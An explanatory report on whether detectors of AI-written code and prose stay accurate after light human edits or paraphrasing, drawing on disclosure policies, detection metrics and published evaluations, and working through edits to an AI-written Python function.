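# Can detection of AI-written code survive light human edits, and can rules rely on it?

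## What an AI-code detector claims, and how its errors are measured

AI-code detection is the attempt to tell whether a large language model wrote a piece of source code. Teachers want it for checking homework, companies for hiring tests, and open-source projects for sorting incoming contributions. Most methods come from earlier work on prose, where detectors lose much of their accuracy when someone paraphrases the text. Code can also be edited in minutes, by renaming variables, deleting comments or altering a few lines, and the program still runs. Rules about AI-written code can rely on detection only to the extent that it stays accurate after such edits.

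Suppose an open-source project requires contributors to declare AI-written code. A contributor takes a function from a coding assistant, renames three variables, deletes the comments and submits it without declaring it. A maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the project, suspects AI wrote the function and runs a detector on it. What could the result show?

Some projects already have rules like this. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* call for openness about a function that a chatbot generated, and about a file "originally generated by a coding assistant but cleaned up by hand". Linebender, a group that builds graphics libraries in Rust, wants contributors to disclose code pasted from a chatbot even if they adjusted it. Under either policy, renaming the three variables does not remove the duty to disclose. Projects also accept model-written code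 without knowing it. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes a patch in Linux 6.15 that a model wrote entirely, including the changelog. Sasha Levin, the developer credited with the patch, had reviewed and tested it. Kernel developers had not yet agreed on a disclosure rule for such tools, and the news surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch, as Corbet wrote in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025).

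### Four claims in one verdict

A detector usually returns a number or a label such as "AI", and people read at least four different claims into it.

One possible claim about a piece of code is that a model wrote all of it. Most datasets are designed for testing this claim, with each sample written entirely by a human or entirely by a model.

Another claim is that a model wrote part of the code. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this is harder to establish. A detector that gives a whole file one score averages a short inserted passage with the human-written majority. The passage is also weaker evidence in itself, because the model wrote it with the human code as input and followed that code's naming and layout. In the opening example, the result therefore depends a good deal on whether the maintainer pastes in the function alone, which is nearly all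 model output, or the whole file, which may be nearly all human-written.

A more ambitious claim is that a particular model wrote the code. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from twenty models and trained a classifier that identified the right model 95.8% of the time among five candidates and 88.5% among all twenty. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports 95.4% among five models for C programs. Both classifiers choose only from a fixed list of models, so they would also attribute code by a person or an unlisted model to one of the listed models. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, set a more open version of the task, with eleven model families, a human class, and some test models that were absent from the training data. Their best classifier picked the right family for 80.7%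 of OpenAI samples, 17.9% of Gemini samples and 7.0% of DeepSeek samples.

The last claim is that somebody copied the code from an existing work. Style cannot settle this, because a person can copy code and a model can produce code that matches nothing. The only way to find out is to compare the code with the work it might come from, so a verdict of "AI" gives a maintainer at most a reason to look. Kernel developers treated copying as a separate worry in the debate that Corbet followed. Linux Foundation guidance told them to make sure that generated code contains no pre-existing copyrighted material, and one developer, Michal Hocko, asked how a maintainer could be expected to know.

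### Where "AI-written" stops

Even the simple claim that a model wrote the code is vague. If a contributor renames three variables in a function drafted by a model, almost anyone would still say the model wrote it. If the contributor then replaces the loop, then the data structure, then the error handling, the function at some point becomes the contributor's own work, but no specific number of changed lines marks that point.

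When a person writes the draft and a model refactors it (tidies the structure while keeping the behaviour), the program's design may be wholly human. In the refactored files that Xu and colleagues built for their tests, about a third of the lines came from the model, scattered in runs with a median length of two lines.

Projects differ on when code from an assistant that completes lines as a programmer types must be disclosed. Linebender exempts single lines and small blocks of boilerplate. Its rule of thumb for Rust is that completions containing several semicolons count as model code and should be disclosed. Graphite's *AI contribution policy*, from a project that makes a graphics editor, also exempts completions of single lines that the contributor would have written anyway. The kernel developer Steve Rostedt proposed requiring disclosure whenever AI creates an algorithm. His test can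 give a different result from one based on length, since a single statement can contain an algorithm and long boilerplate may not.

Researchers label code that is part human and part AI in two ways. Xu and colleagues count a file as AI-involved if a model generated or substantially changed any part of it. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) remark that purely AI-generated code is rare in practice, and they put mixed samples in a separate class, "machine-refined". This class covers code where a model continued what a human had started, filled a gap in human code or rewrote a human program. The opening example fits none of these cases, because it starts from a model's code and they all start from human code.

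Here, AI-written code means code whose whole text a model produced, and AI-involved code means a file in which a model generated or substantially changed any part. Under these definitions, the contributor's function stopped being AI-written with the first renamed variable, but it is still AI-involved.

Whether a classifier's answer counts as an error can depend on the convention used. AICD Bench tested classifiers with four labels (human, AI, hybrid, and adversarial, which means code made to look human). The best classifier labelled 58% of the hybrid samples as fully AI. Those answers are correct under the any-part convention, which counts code as AI-written if any part of it is, so the classifier missed only the 2% of hybrids that it labelled human. Merging the three machine labels does not reduce the errors on human code, because the 23% of human samples that received one of those labels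 are still misclassified.

Labeling code line by line still leaves the difficulty of deciding who wrote an edited line. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) had models replace passages in human-written Python files, then compared the versions and labeled surviving lines as human and new lines as AI. They labeled trivial lines, such as blank lines and lone brackets, separately because authorship means little there. Applied in reverse to the opening example, this method would count every line with a renamed variable as the contributor's.

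### Three kinds of evidence

Style detectors work from the finished text alone, and come in two families. The first uses token probabilities. A language model produces code one token at a time (a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol) and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. A detector can run finished code through such a model and record how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. For a file of T tokens, a simple score is the average log-probability:

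$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The assumption is that machine-written code is more predictable and so scores higher. Patterson and colleagues explain a refinement that makes small changes to the text and measures how far its probability drops, which tends to be further for machine text. The second family, trained classifiers, doesn't need this assumption. Developers train a neural network on many samples labelled "human" or "AI" until its output separates them, using whatever features work on those samples. Variable names and comments affect both kinds of score, so the contributor's edits can change them.

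A watermark is a statistical pattern embedded in the output as the model generates it. In a common design, a secret key sorts the possible next tokens into two groups at each step, and the generator picks from the favoured group somewhat more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key can later count the favoured tokens, and a large excess is hard to explain by chance. The maintainer can use this only if the assistant's provider embedded a watermark and offers a way to check for it. Code also leaves less room for the pattern than prose does, because the language or the surrounding program often nearly forces the next token. The model had a freer choice in names and comments, which are what the contributor changed.

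A provenance record describes how code was produced. It is made at the time and kept beside the code, for instance in the message that accompanies a change. A September 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gave a format for one, a line reading "Assisted-by: LLM". Renaming variables doesn't change that line, and the record doesn't rely on any trace in the code itself. But somebody has to make the record, and in the example nobody did.

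### Counting the errors

Style detectors and watermark checks both give each code sample a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written samples that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written samples that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either.

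Take an invented detector that scores 100 human-written and 100 AI-written functions, where a higher score means more machine-like:

| Score | Human-written functions | AI-written functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 |

With the threshold at 5, the detector catches all 100 AI functions and wrongly flags 10 of the 100 human ones, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 100% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%. A project that can't accept falsely accusing one in ten honest contributors has to raise the threshold. At 9, the detector wrongly flags one human function and catches 20 AI functions, so its TPR at 1% FPR is 20%.

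AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random AI sample scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 AI and 100 human functions in the table form 10,000 pairs. Each of the 20 AI functions with a score of 9 scores above 99 human ones, which accounts for 1,980 pairs, and each of the 80 with a score of 5 scores above 90, which accounts for 7,200. The AUROC is therefore 9,180/10,000, or 0.918. Despite this high AUROC, the detector misses four in five AI functions at the 1% setting.

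A second invented detector gives 99 human functions a score of 2 and one a 10, and it gives 93 AI functions a 9 and seven a 1. Its AUROC is 0.921, practically the same as the first detector's, but at 1% FPR it catches 93% of the AI functions. AUROC does not separate the two detectors because it equals the average TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1%, where a cautious project has to work, makes up a hundredth of that average.

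Real detectors can also lose much of their TPR at a low FPR while AUROC barely changes. When Xu and colleagues removed comment tokens from their detector's scoring, AUROC fell only from 0.837 to 0.802, but TPR at 1% FPR fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. The drop in TPR is the relevant one for the example, since the contributor deleted the comments. They also ran detectors on DroidCollection, the dataset from *Droid*, without training on it. The detector with the best AUROC, 0.725, caught 5.7% of the AI-involved files at 1% FPR, while another with a lower AUROC caught 14.5%. AUROC is still useful for seeing where the signal is. The strongest conventional classifier in the same study scored 0.945 to 0.963 on files that a model wrote from scratch, but 0.647 and 0.565 on two sets where model text sat inside human code. It could therefore support the claim that a model wrote a whole file far better than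 the claim that a model wrote part of one.

Many papers report F1 instead. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are AI, recall is another name for TPR, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Recall can be high while precision is low. One detector that Patterson and colleagues tested caught 99.4% of the AI lines in files that one of their models had edited, but only 26.6% of the lines it flagged were AI, which gave an F1 of 0.42. These figures count only nontrivial lines. F1 also depends on the mix of samples. In the main test set of *From Tokens to Files*, AI-involved files outnumber human ones by more than four to one, so a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.903 and an accuracy of 82%. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class, penalises flagging everything.

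A detector's false-positive rate also depends on how much code it judges at once. Xu and colleagues ran their detectors on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when models wrote very little code. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the files, but 9.9% of eight-line blocks and 17.3% of single lines. A tool that highlights suspicious lines for a reviewer therefore needs its own calibration. The chance that a flagged function came from a model can't be calculated from these rates alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of AI code among everything the maintainer checks.

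### The argument to test

The case for resting a disclosure rule, or any rule about where code came from, on detection has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. **Code carries a trace of AI authorship.** Finished code from a model has to differ from human code in some way that a detector can pick up, whether by habit of style or because a provider put a watermark there.
2. **The trace survives light edits.** It has to be there after the contributor has spent five minutes on the function. The answer may differ from edit to edit, since a detector could withstand renaming and still depend heavily on comments.
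3. **The remaining errors are small enough to act on.** What counts as small depends on the action. A maintainer who asks a contributor a polite question can live with more false alarms than one who bans people.
4. **Applying the rule requires knowing who wrote the code.** For a duty to declare AI-written code this is true by definition. Other duties are less clear. The kernel's guidelines also expect contributors to understand and defend everything they submit, and a maintainer can check that by asking about the code, whoever or whatever wrote it.

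## How paraphrasing defeats detectors of AI-written prose

Researchers have tested the second premise, that a trace of AI authorship survives editing, longest on prose. The usual test is a paraphrase attack, in which someone rewords AI-written text, by hand or with another model, to stop a detector from flagging it.

### Why rewording works

Probability-based detectors rely on AI text being more predictable than human text, and paraphrasing replaces some of the likely words with less likely ones. Suppose a 100-token passage has an average log-probability of −2, and someone replaces 20 tokens that scored −1 each with synonyms that score −6, hardly changing the meaning. If the scores of neighbouring tokens stay the same, the total drops by 100 and the average falls to −3, which may be where human writing usually falls.

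Rewording also makes detectors less likely to flag text written by people. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and those that all seven flagged had especially predictable wording. When Liang's team asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained more AI writing.

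Trained classifiers can also use features such as punctuation or sentence structure, so swapping single words tends to affect them less. A paraphrase that also restructures the sentences changes more of the features they depend on.

### The DIPPER experiment

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, ran the experiment that most later work starts from. They trained DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, on 6.3 million pairs of English passages. Each pair came from two translations of the same passage in a foreign novel, so the two were in effect paraphrases of each other. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs and takes the surrounding text into account, whereas most earlier paraphrasers handled one sentence at a time. Users can set how many words it changes and how much it reorders the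 content. A word setting of 20 changes roughly 20% of the words.

They had three language models continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, and DIPPER paraphrased each continuation once, without checking the result against any detector. They then tried five detectors:

- a watermark
- DetectGPT, which uses the method of making small changes and measuring the drop in probability
- OpenAI's own classifier
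- GPTZero, a commercial product
- RankGen, a model for scoring continuations that nobody had designed as a detector

These are the percentages of texts by the model GPT-2 XL that each one caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts:

| Words changed (setting) | Watermark | DetectGPT | OpenAI classifier | GPTZero | RankGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 100.0 | 70.3 | 21.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
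| 20 | 97.1 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 85.8 | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 18.0 |
| 60 | 68.9 | 8.7 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 19.8 |
| 60, with reordering | 57.2 | 4.6 | 14.8 | 1.2 | 28.5 |

DetectGPT lost more than half of its detections at the mildest paraphrasing setting. Even at the strongest setting, 94% of the paraphrases were closer in meaning to the original, by an automatic measure of similarity, than the average pair of human paraphrases are to each other.

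Only the watermark and DetectGPT, though, had detection rates high enough for paraphrasing to cause a large drop. OpenAI's classifier caught about a fifth of the texts before paraphrasing, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. On text from the larger GPT-3.5, DetectGPT caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, even without paraphrasing. RankGen's detection rate rose after paraphrasing because it penalises poor continuations, and the paraphrases fitted their prompts less well than the originals did.

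The watermark held up best against a single pass of paraphrasing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues ran DIPPER repeatedly on its own output in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). For watermarked text from another model, one pass cut the detection rate, at a 1% false positive rate, from 99.8% to 80.7%, and five passes cut it to below 20%. Human raters gave 70% of these paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content.

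### Searching the provider's own output

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which a company that runs a language model stores everything the model produces. When someone submits a suspicious text, the company searches its store for the most similar entry. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the company reports that the text probably came from the model. This method does not depend on style. A paraphrase changes the wording but has to keep the content, so its source should still be the closest match in the store.

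They compared two ways of measuring similarity. One turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning. The other, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula based on shared words, and it did better. With a store of 3,000 GPT-2 XL answers to questions, BM25 found 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased ones at 1% FPR, against 55.8% for the watermark. A real provider would have far more text to search, so they repeated the test with 15 million stored passages. BM25 still found 97.3% of paraphrases when the passages resembled books from Project Gutenberg. When they resembled Wikipedia articles, it found 80.4%, down from 90.0% with one million passages, so a larger store does reduce detection for some kinds of text.

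The method also needs enough text to match. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the query was 20 words long, and its detection rate levelled off at around 50 tokens. Storage is a smaller problem, which Krishna and colleagues estimated at about 5 terabytes a month for ChatGPT in 2023. The need for the provider to take part is a bigger obstacle, since nobody keeps a central log of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers. Letting outsiders query a store of all users' outputs also risks users' privacy, even if the outsiders only get a yes-or-no answer.

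Sadasivan and colleagues found two ways to make retrieval fail. The first is repeated paraphrasing, which reduced its accuracy to below about 60% after five rounds. The second produces false accusations. Someone asks the model to paraphrase an essay that a student wrote unaided, the paraphrase goes into the store of model outputs, and the student's original then matches it. This worked every time they tried it. A match therefore shows that the model once produced something similar, but not which text came first.

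### Is there a limit on every detector?

Sadasivan and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that detection would get harder as models improve. It uses total variation distance (TV), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For every possible text x, let H(x) be the probability that a human source produces it and M(x) the probability that the model does. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x)-H(x)|$$

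TV is 0 if every text is equally likely to come from either source, and 1 if no text could come from both. Schnell describes it as what remains after subtracting the overlap. At a TV of 0.2, the two distributions share 80% of their probability, and even the best possible detector would be wrong 40% of the time on an equal mix of human and AI texts.

For any set of texts, the probability that the model produces one of them exceeds the probability that the human source does by at most TV. The texts that a detector flags are such a set, so its TPR can exceed its FPR by at most TV. AUROC is the average TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and averaging this ceiling gives

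$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\int_0^1 \min(x+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,dx=\frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With the same TV and a strict threshold of 1% FPR, no detector could catch more than 21% of the AI texts. Catching 90% at that threshold would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the pessimistic forecast also requires that better models write more like people and so shrink TV. Sadasivan and colleagues offered some evidence for this. In a toy language where they could calculate TV exactly, larger models came closer to the true distribution, and the researchers' estimates of TV for GPT-2 also fell with model size. They acknowledged that nobody can estimate TV very precisely for real text.

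The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV when a detector succeeds. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested Binoculars, a detector that compares how improbable a text is under two related language models. At 1% FPR, it caught 93.5% of the texts that four small open-weight models had written from scratch, so TV between those texts and the human ones must have been at least about 0.92. Evidently, models can write fluently without writing the way people do.

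Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic because it covers a single sample. A detector can often look at many, such as all the posts from one social media account, and small differences add up. Suppose people choose the first of two synonyms 40% of the time and a model chooses it 60%. The TV for one choice is 0.2, so one choice reveals very little. Over 100 independent choices, a rule that flags 52 or more uses of the first synonym would flag about 1% of people and would flag the model about 96% of the time.

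In general, they showed that TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. If one sample has a TV of δ, the number needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

so halving the difference quadruples the amount of text needed. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two samples together. Paraphrasing cost a trained detector about 15% of its performance, but performance still improved with length.

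The two results are compatible, as Schnell points out. Sadasivan and colleagues consider what happens when a better model or a paraphraser brings the distributions of human and AI text closer together. Chakraborty and colleagues take the remaining difference as given and ask how much text a detector needs to exploit it. Their result requires every sample to come from the same source, and more samples are needed if they aren't independent. It also describes the best possible detector, which knows both distributions exactly. Schnell doubts that human writing even has a single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft produce very different text.

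The reply is of little help to someone judging one short piece. When Shill and Nandi (2026) cut texts to 50 words in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the TPR of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, fell from 72% to 32% at the 1% threshold. Binoculars did about as well on short texts as on long ones, so the effect varies by detector.

The impossibility result doesn't cover retrieval, though Krishna and colleagues say that retrieval contradicts it. The bound applies to detectors that use only the text, and retrieval also uses a record of what the model produced.

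### Stronger paraphrasers, and detectors trained against them

A single pass through DIPPER does less damage to newer detectors. Shill and Nandi tested it on nine, and the share of AI texts caught at the 1% threshold fell from 74% to 68% for Binoculars and from 69% to 59% for Fast-DetectGPT. All nine caught fewer texts, but AUROC rose for five of them, including Binoculars (from 0.854 to 0.935), so a developer who checked only AUROC would miss the loss. They attribute the rise to DIPPER being a language model that leaves its own signature, which makes the AI texts score more alike.

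Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, used a detector to steer a paraphrasing model towards wording that the detector scored as human, then tested the results on eight detectors. With OpenAI's older RoBERTa-Large classifier as the guide, TPR at 1% FPR fell by 88% on average, compared with 30% when the same model paraphrased without a guide. These are relative drops, and some of the detectors caught little AI text to begin with. RADAR, a classifier trained to resist paraphrasing, went from 12.4% to 4.4%. The larger absolute drops are more informative. A classifier trained on the varied MAGE dataset went from 76.8% to 14.2%, and detection of one of the two watermarks went from 100% to 13.1%.

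Only one of the eight detectors was used to steer the text, but paraphrases that evaded it largely evaded the other seven too. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all converge on similar statistics of human writing. If so, keeping a detector secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can practise on a public one. The paraphrases also stayed readable, with GPT-4o rating 87% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality.

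Training a detector on paraphrased text helps it catch such text. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 paraphrasing tools and "humanizers", online services that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. All three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. On student essays, at a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero caught 99.7% of AI texts before humanizing and 60.0% afterwards, while Binoculars fell from 94.2% to 28.2%. The researchers' own model, trained partly on humanized text, fell only from 100% to 98.3%. It even caught 93.2% of texts from a humanizer they had trained specifically to beat it.

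For this training they humanized both human and AI documents and kept the original labels, so that the model would learn to ignore the humanizing. Much of the model's strength did not depend on this step, since a version that had seen no humanized text still caught 95.7% at a 5% false positive rate. The benefit is clearer at the default threshold, where the extra training raised detection of humanized text from 73.1% to 97.5%, but also raised the share of human essays wrongly flagged from 0.27% to 3.4%. Adding output from the lower-quality humanizers raised false positives to 6%.

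Other results make it doubtful that such training carries over to new material. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which tested AI rewrites of scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram's detector missed 19.4% of the rewrites before humanizing and 98.5% after. GPTZero missed 44.2% and 96.0%. HC3 PLUS, a dataset of ChatGPT answers, includes a section of answers that were translated, summarized or paraphrased. Perrone and Romano cite a result from *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), in which classifiers that were nearly perfect on unaltered answers lost roughly 12 to 13 points of balanced accuracy on that section. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of AI and human texts that a detector gets right. In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), adding paraphrases to the training data helped slightly on the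 same section but substantially lowered robustness on other datasets. A likely reason is that a classifier that learns to treat reworded versions as equivalent also learns to ignore small stylistic signals that it needs elsewhere.

### When the original was human

Paraphrase tests usually start from AI text. People also ask models to reword what they wrote themselves, and Perrone and Romano set up their benchmark to compare the two. They took 1,800 human texts and four open-weight models. For each text, each model wrote a new piece on the same topic, rewrote that piece, and rewrote the human original. The three strongest detectors caught these percentages at 1% FPR:

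| Detector | AI text | AI text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5 | 83.0 | 15.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2 | 78.3 | 30.8 |
| RADAR | 66.8 | 64.6 | 12.2 |

Running AI-written text through the same model a second time removed little of the signal that detectors use. Human text rewritten by a model mostly escaped detection, even though the model had chosen the final wording. This counts as a detection error only if any AI contribution makes a text AI-written.

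Perrone and Romano warn that the comparison is confounded, because the models changed the human texts more than they changed their own. The edit distance, where 0 means no change, was 0.60 for human text and 0.35 for AI text. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Heavier rewriting of a human text should leave more machine wording to detect, yet these were the texts the detectors missed.

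### What small edits do

Light editing may cause a detector to flag a person's writing because of a few AI edits, or to miss AI text after a few changes.

Whether detectors flag human writing that AI has lightly polished depends heavily on the threshold. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tests human texts polished by AI to different degrees. GLTR, an early statistical detector, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts, 40.9% of those given "extremely minor" polishing by GPT-4o, and 26.9% of those where AI edits made up 1% of the text. After the lightest polishing by a Llama 2 model, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 42.6% and 64.7%. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports results on the same dataset at a much stricter threshold, set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Four existing detectors flagged between 1.5% and 7.8% of the most lightly polished texts, which is still at least 15 times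 that rate.

A detector that flags no unedited human text can still flag human text that AI has lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after light AI editing Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Authors who used a model to tidy an abstract were far more likely to be flagged than those who had a model rewrite it and then humanized the result.

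*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) has the most direct measurement of how the effect grows with the amount of editing. It uses 936 human drafts, each with three AI-edited versions in which the model changed a progressively larger share. The task was to tell the drafts from 936 texts that models had written from scratch, with the threshold reset each time to flag 5% of the drafts:

| Share of the human draft that AI edited | AUROC | AI-written texts caught at 5% FPR |
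|---|---|---|
| None | 0.935 | 79.1% |
| 20–40% | 0.881 | 69.4% |
| 40–60% | 0.823 | 58.4% |
| 60–80% | 0.777 | 52.4% |

The decline is fairly steady, and the drafts never suddenly start to look machine-written. These figures are for the new detector the paper proposes.

Changing a few words of AI-written prose rarely gets it past a trained classifier. In *Navigating the Shadows* (2024), replacing 1% of the words, or one or two per article, got about 1% of articles past a RoBERTa classifier. Replacing 7%, or around ten words, got more than 10% of articles past it.

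Probability-based detectors are much more fragile. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, which preserved the meaning better than DIPPER did. At the 1% threshold, the detection rate fell from 74% to 30% for Binoculars and from 69% to 22% for Fast-DetectGPT. The two trained classifiers in the same test lost less, with RADAR falling from 24% to 16%, but they had caught few texts even before the replacement. Binoculars lost 44 points when a fifth of the words were swapped, but only six when DIPPER rewrote the whole text.

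*Stumbling Blocks* (2024) found the same ordering when it held the amount of change fixed: word substitution evaded detectors more often than sentence-level paraphrasing did. In some cases a trained detector's performance fell at first and then recovered as the changes became more extensive. The suggested reason is that a thorough paraphrase replaces the original model's signature with the paraphraser's, whereas scattered substitutions disrupt the original without adding enough of a new one. The loss in detection therefore depends less on the amount of editing than on whether the edits change the features that a particular detector uses.

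Some small edits can be undone. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human documents, one simple detector flagged 98% of the documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Removing the characters before scoring brought the rate back to 1%. No clean-up can undo synonym swaps this way, because the edited text contains no record of the original words.

In all of these tests, software made the changes to the AI text. For *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced annotators edited 2,187 AI responses by hand, correcting facts and improving the style, and two models edited the same responses for comparison. Across 33 detector configurations, the human-edited text evaded detection, while the model-edited text seldom passed as human. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each response, but the annotators changed about 70% on average, because rewriting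 a whole passage was often easier than repairing it.

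## What a light edit to code is, and how it differs from rewording prose

Code is easier to repair than the prose that Beemo's annotators edited. A programmer can change only one name or number and still have a working program. Whether detection survives editing therefore depends on which edits people make, and some edits change far more text than others.

### One function, seven edits

Suppose a coding assistant wrote this Python function, which reads a file of names and prices:

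```python
def load_prices(path):
    # Read one name and one price per line
    prices = {}
    with open(path) as f:
        for line in f:
            parts = line.strip().split(',')
            # Each row needs a name and a price
            if len(parts) != 2:
                raise ValueError('Invalid row')
            name, price = parts
            prices[name] = round(float(price), 2)
    return prices
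```

The table takes it through seven edits, each applied to the result of the one before. The amounts of effort are rough guesses.

| Edit | Text changed | Behaviour | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a formatter | 2 of 12 lines (single quotes become double) | Same | One command |
| Delete the comments | 2 of 12 lines disappear | Same | Seconds |
| Rename three variables | 7 of 10 lines | Same | Under a minute |
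| Change a constant and an error message | 2 of 10 lines | Different rounding, different message | About a minute |
| Add logging | 1 new line, plus a set-up line or two elsewhere in the file | Same result, but also writes to a log | A minute or two |
| Extract a helper function | 3 lines move, 1 changes, 2 are new | Same | A few minutes |
| Have another model rewrite it | Nearly everything | Supposed to be the same | One prompt, then checking |

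After the first five edits, the function looks like this:

```python
def load_prices(path):
    table = {}
    with open(path) as f:
        for row in f:
            fields = row.strip().split(",")
            if len(fields) != 2:
                raise ValueError("Expected a name and a price")
            name, price = fields
            table[name] = round(float(price), 4)
    logger.info("Loaded %d prices", len(table))
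    return table
```

Only two of the original twelve lines, the ones starting with `def` and `with`, are exactly as the assistant wrote them. Someone comparing the versions line by line could conclude that the contributor had rewritten almost everything. But 58 of the original code's 69 tokens (84%) are unchanged, counting each name, number, string and symbol as one token and leaving out comments. Renaming explains most of the discrepancy, because three renaming decisions changed eight tokens spread over seven lines.

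A light edit is a small change that a person makes to existing code in minutes. The first five edits all qualify, and they leave every statement the assistant wrote in its original place and doing its original job. Extracting a helper is past the limit because it moves three of those lines into a new function, which changes how the program is divided up. This boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since many editors can extract a helper with a single command. Structure is still a better guide than the amount of text changed, because renaming touches more lines than extracting the helper does. It is also a better guide than effort, because asking a model for a rewrite takes one sentence. The rewrite is well past the boundary, and it replaces one model's text with another's, so a detector that still flags the function as AI-written would be right.

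Light edits can change what a program does, and some heavier ones don't. A behaviour-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not what the program does. Formatting, deleting comments, renaming and extracting the helper qualify here, while the new constant and the logging don't. Researchers sometimes use the term loosely. Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, count inserting a print statement as "semantic-preserving", although the program then prints something extra. Even renaming can break other code. If the contributor had renamed `path`, any other code that calls `load_prices(path="prices.csv")` would stop working.

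A rewrite by another model needs the most checking. The model might well replace the hand-written splitting code with Python's standard module for comma-separated files. The new version would accept a quoted name that contains a comma, which the original rejects with an error.

### Ordinary editing and evasion

Programmers often make each of the first five edits for ordinary reasons. Many projects require contributors to run a formatter. A reviewer might ask for names that match the rest of the file, or for the removal of comments that only repeat the code. Someone who wants to hide the function's origin could make the same changes and produce an identical file, so a detector that looks only at the finished code could not distinguish routine cleanup from an attempt to hide the origin.

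The cues that detectors use have the same limitation. Orel and colleagues wrote a prompt asking a language model to classify code as human, AI, hybrid or adversarial. The prompt lists cues to consider, including how descriptive the names are, how dense and uniform the comments are, whether type annotations are perfectly consistent, and whether the layout looks like a formatter's output. It contrasts these with an idiosyncratic style, small inconsistencies and to-do notes. Anyone adapting code to a project's conventions changes several of these cues without meaning to mislead. Edits can also make human code look AI-written, because running a formatter gives it the tidy layout that the prompt associates with AI. The prompt's "adversarial" class is for output from a model trained to imitate people, so it doesn't separate honest human editors from dishonest ones either.

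How much this matters depends on the rule. A duty to disclose AI-written code, like Linebender's, applies whatever the reason for the edits, but a penalty for deliberate concealment depends on intent. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier versions of the file or the contributor's own account.

Evading detection also takes effort, and people who check student programs for copying have long relied on that. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, explain that plagiarism detectors work only while beating them takes more effort than doing the assignment. Disguising a program by hand is tedious and requires understanding it, which used to put beginners off, but automated tools have removed most of that effort. Someone hiding AI authorship may not even need such tools. If deleting comments and renaming variables is enough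 to fool a detector, they can do it in a couple of minutes with hardly any understanding of the program.

### What developers do with AI-written code

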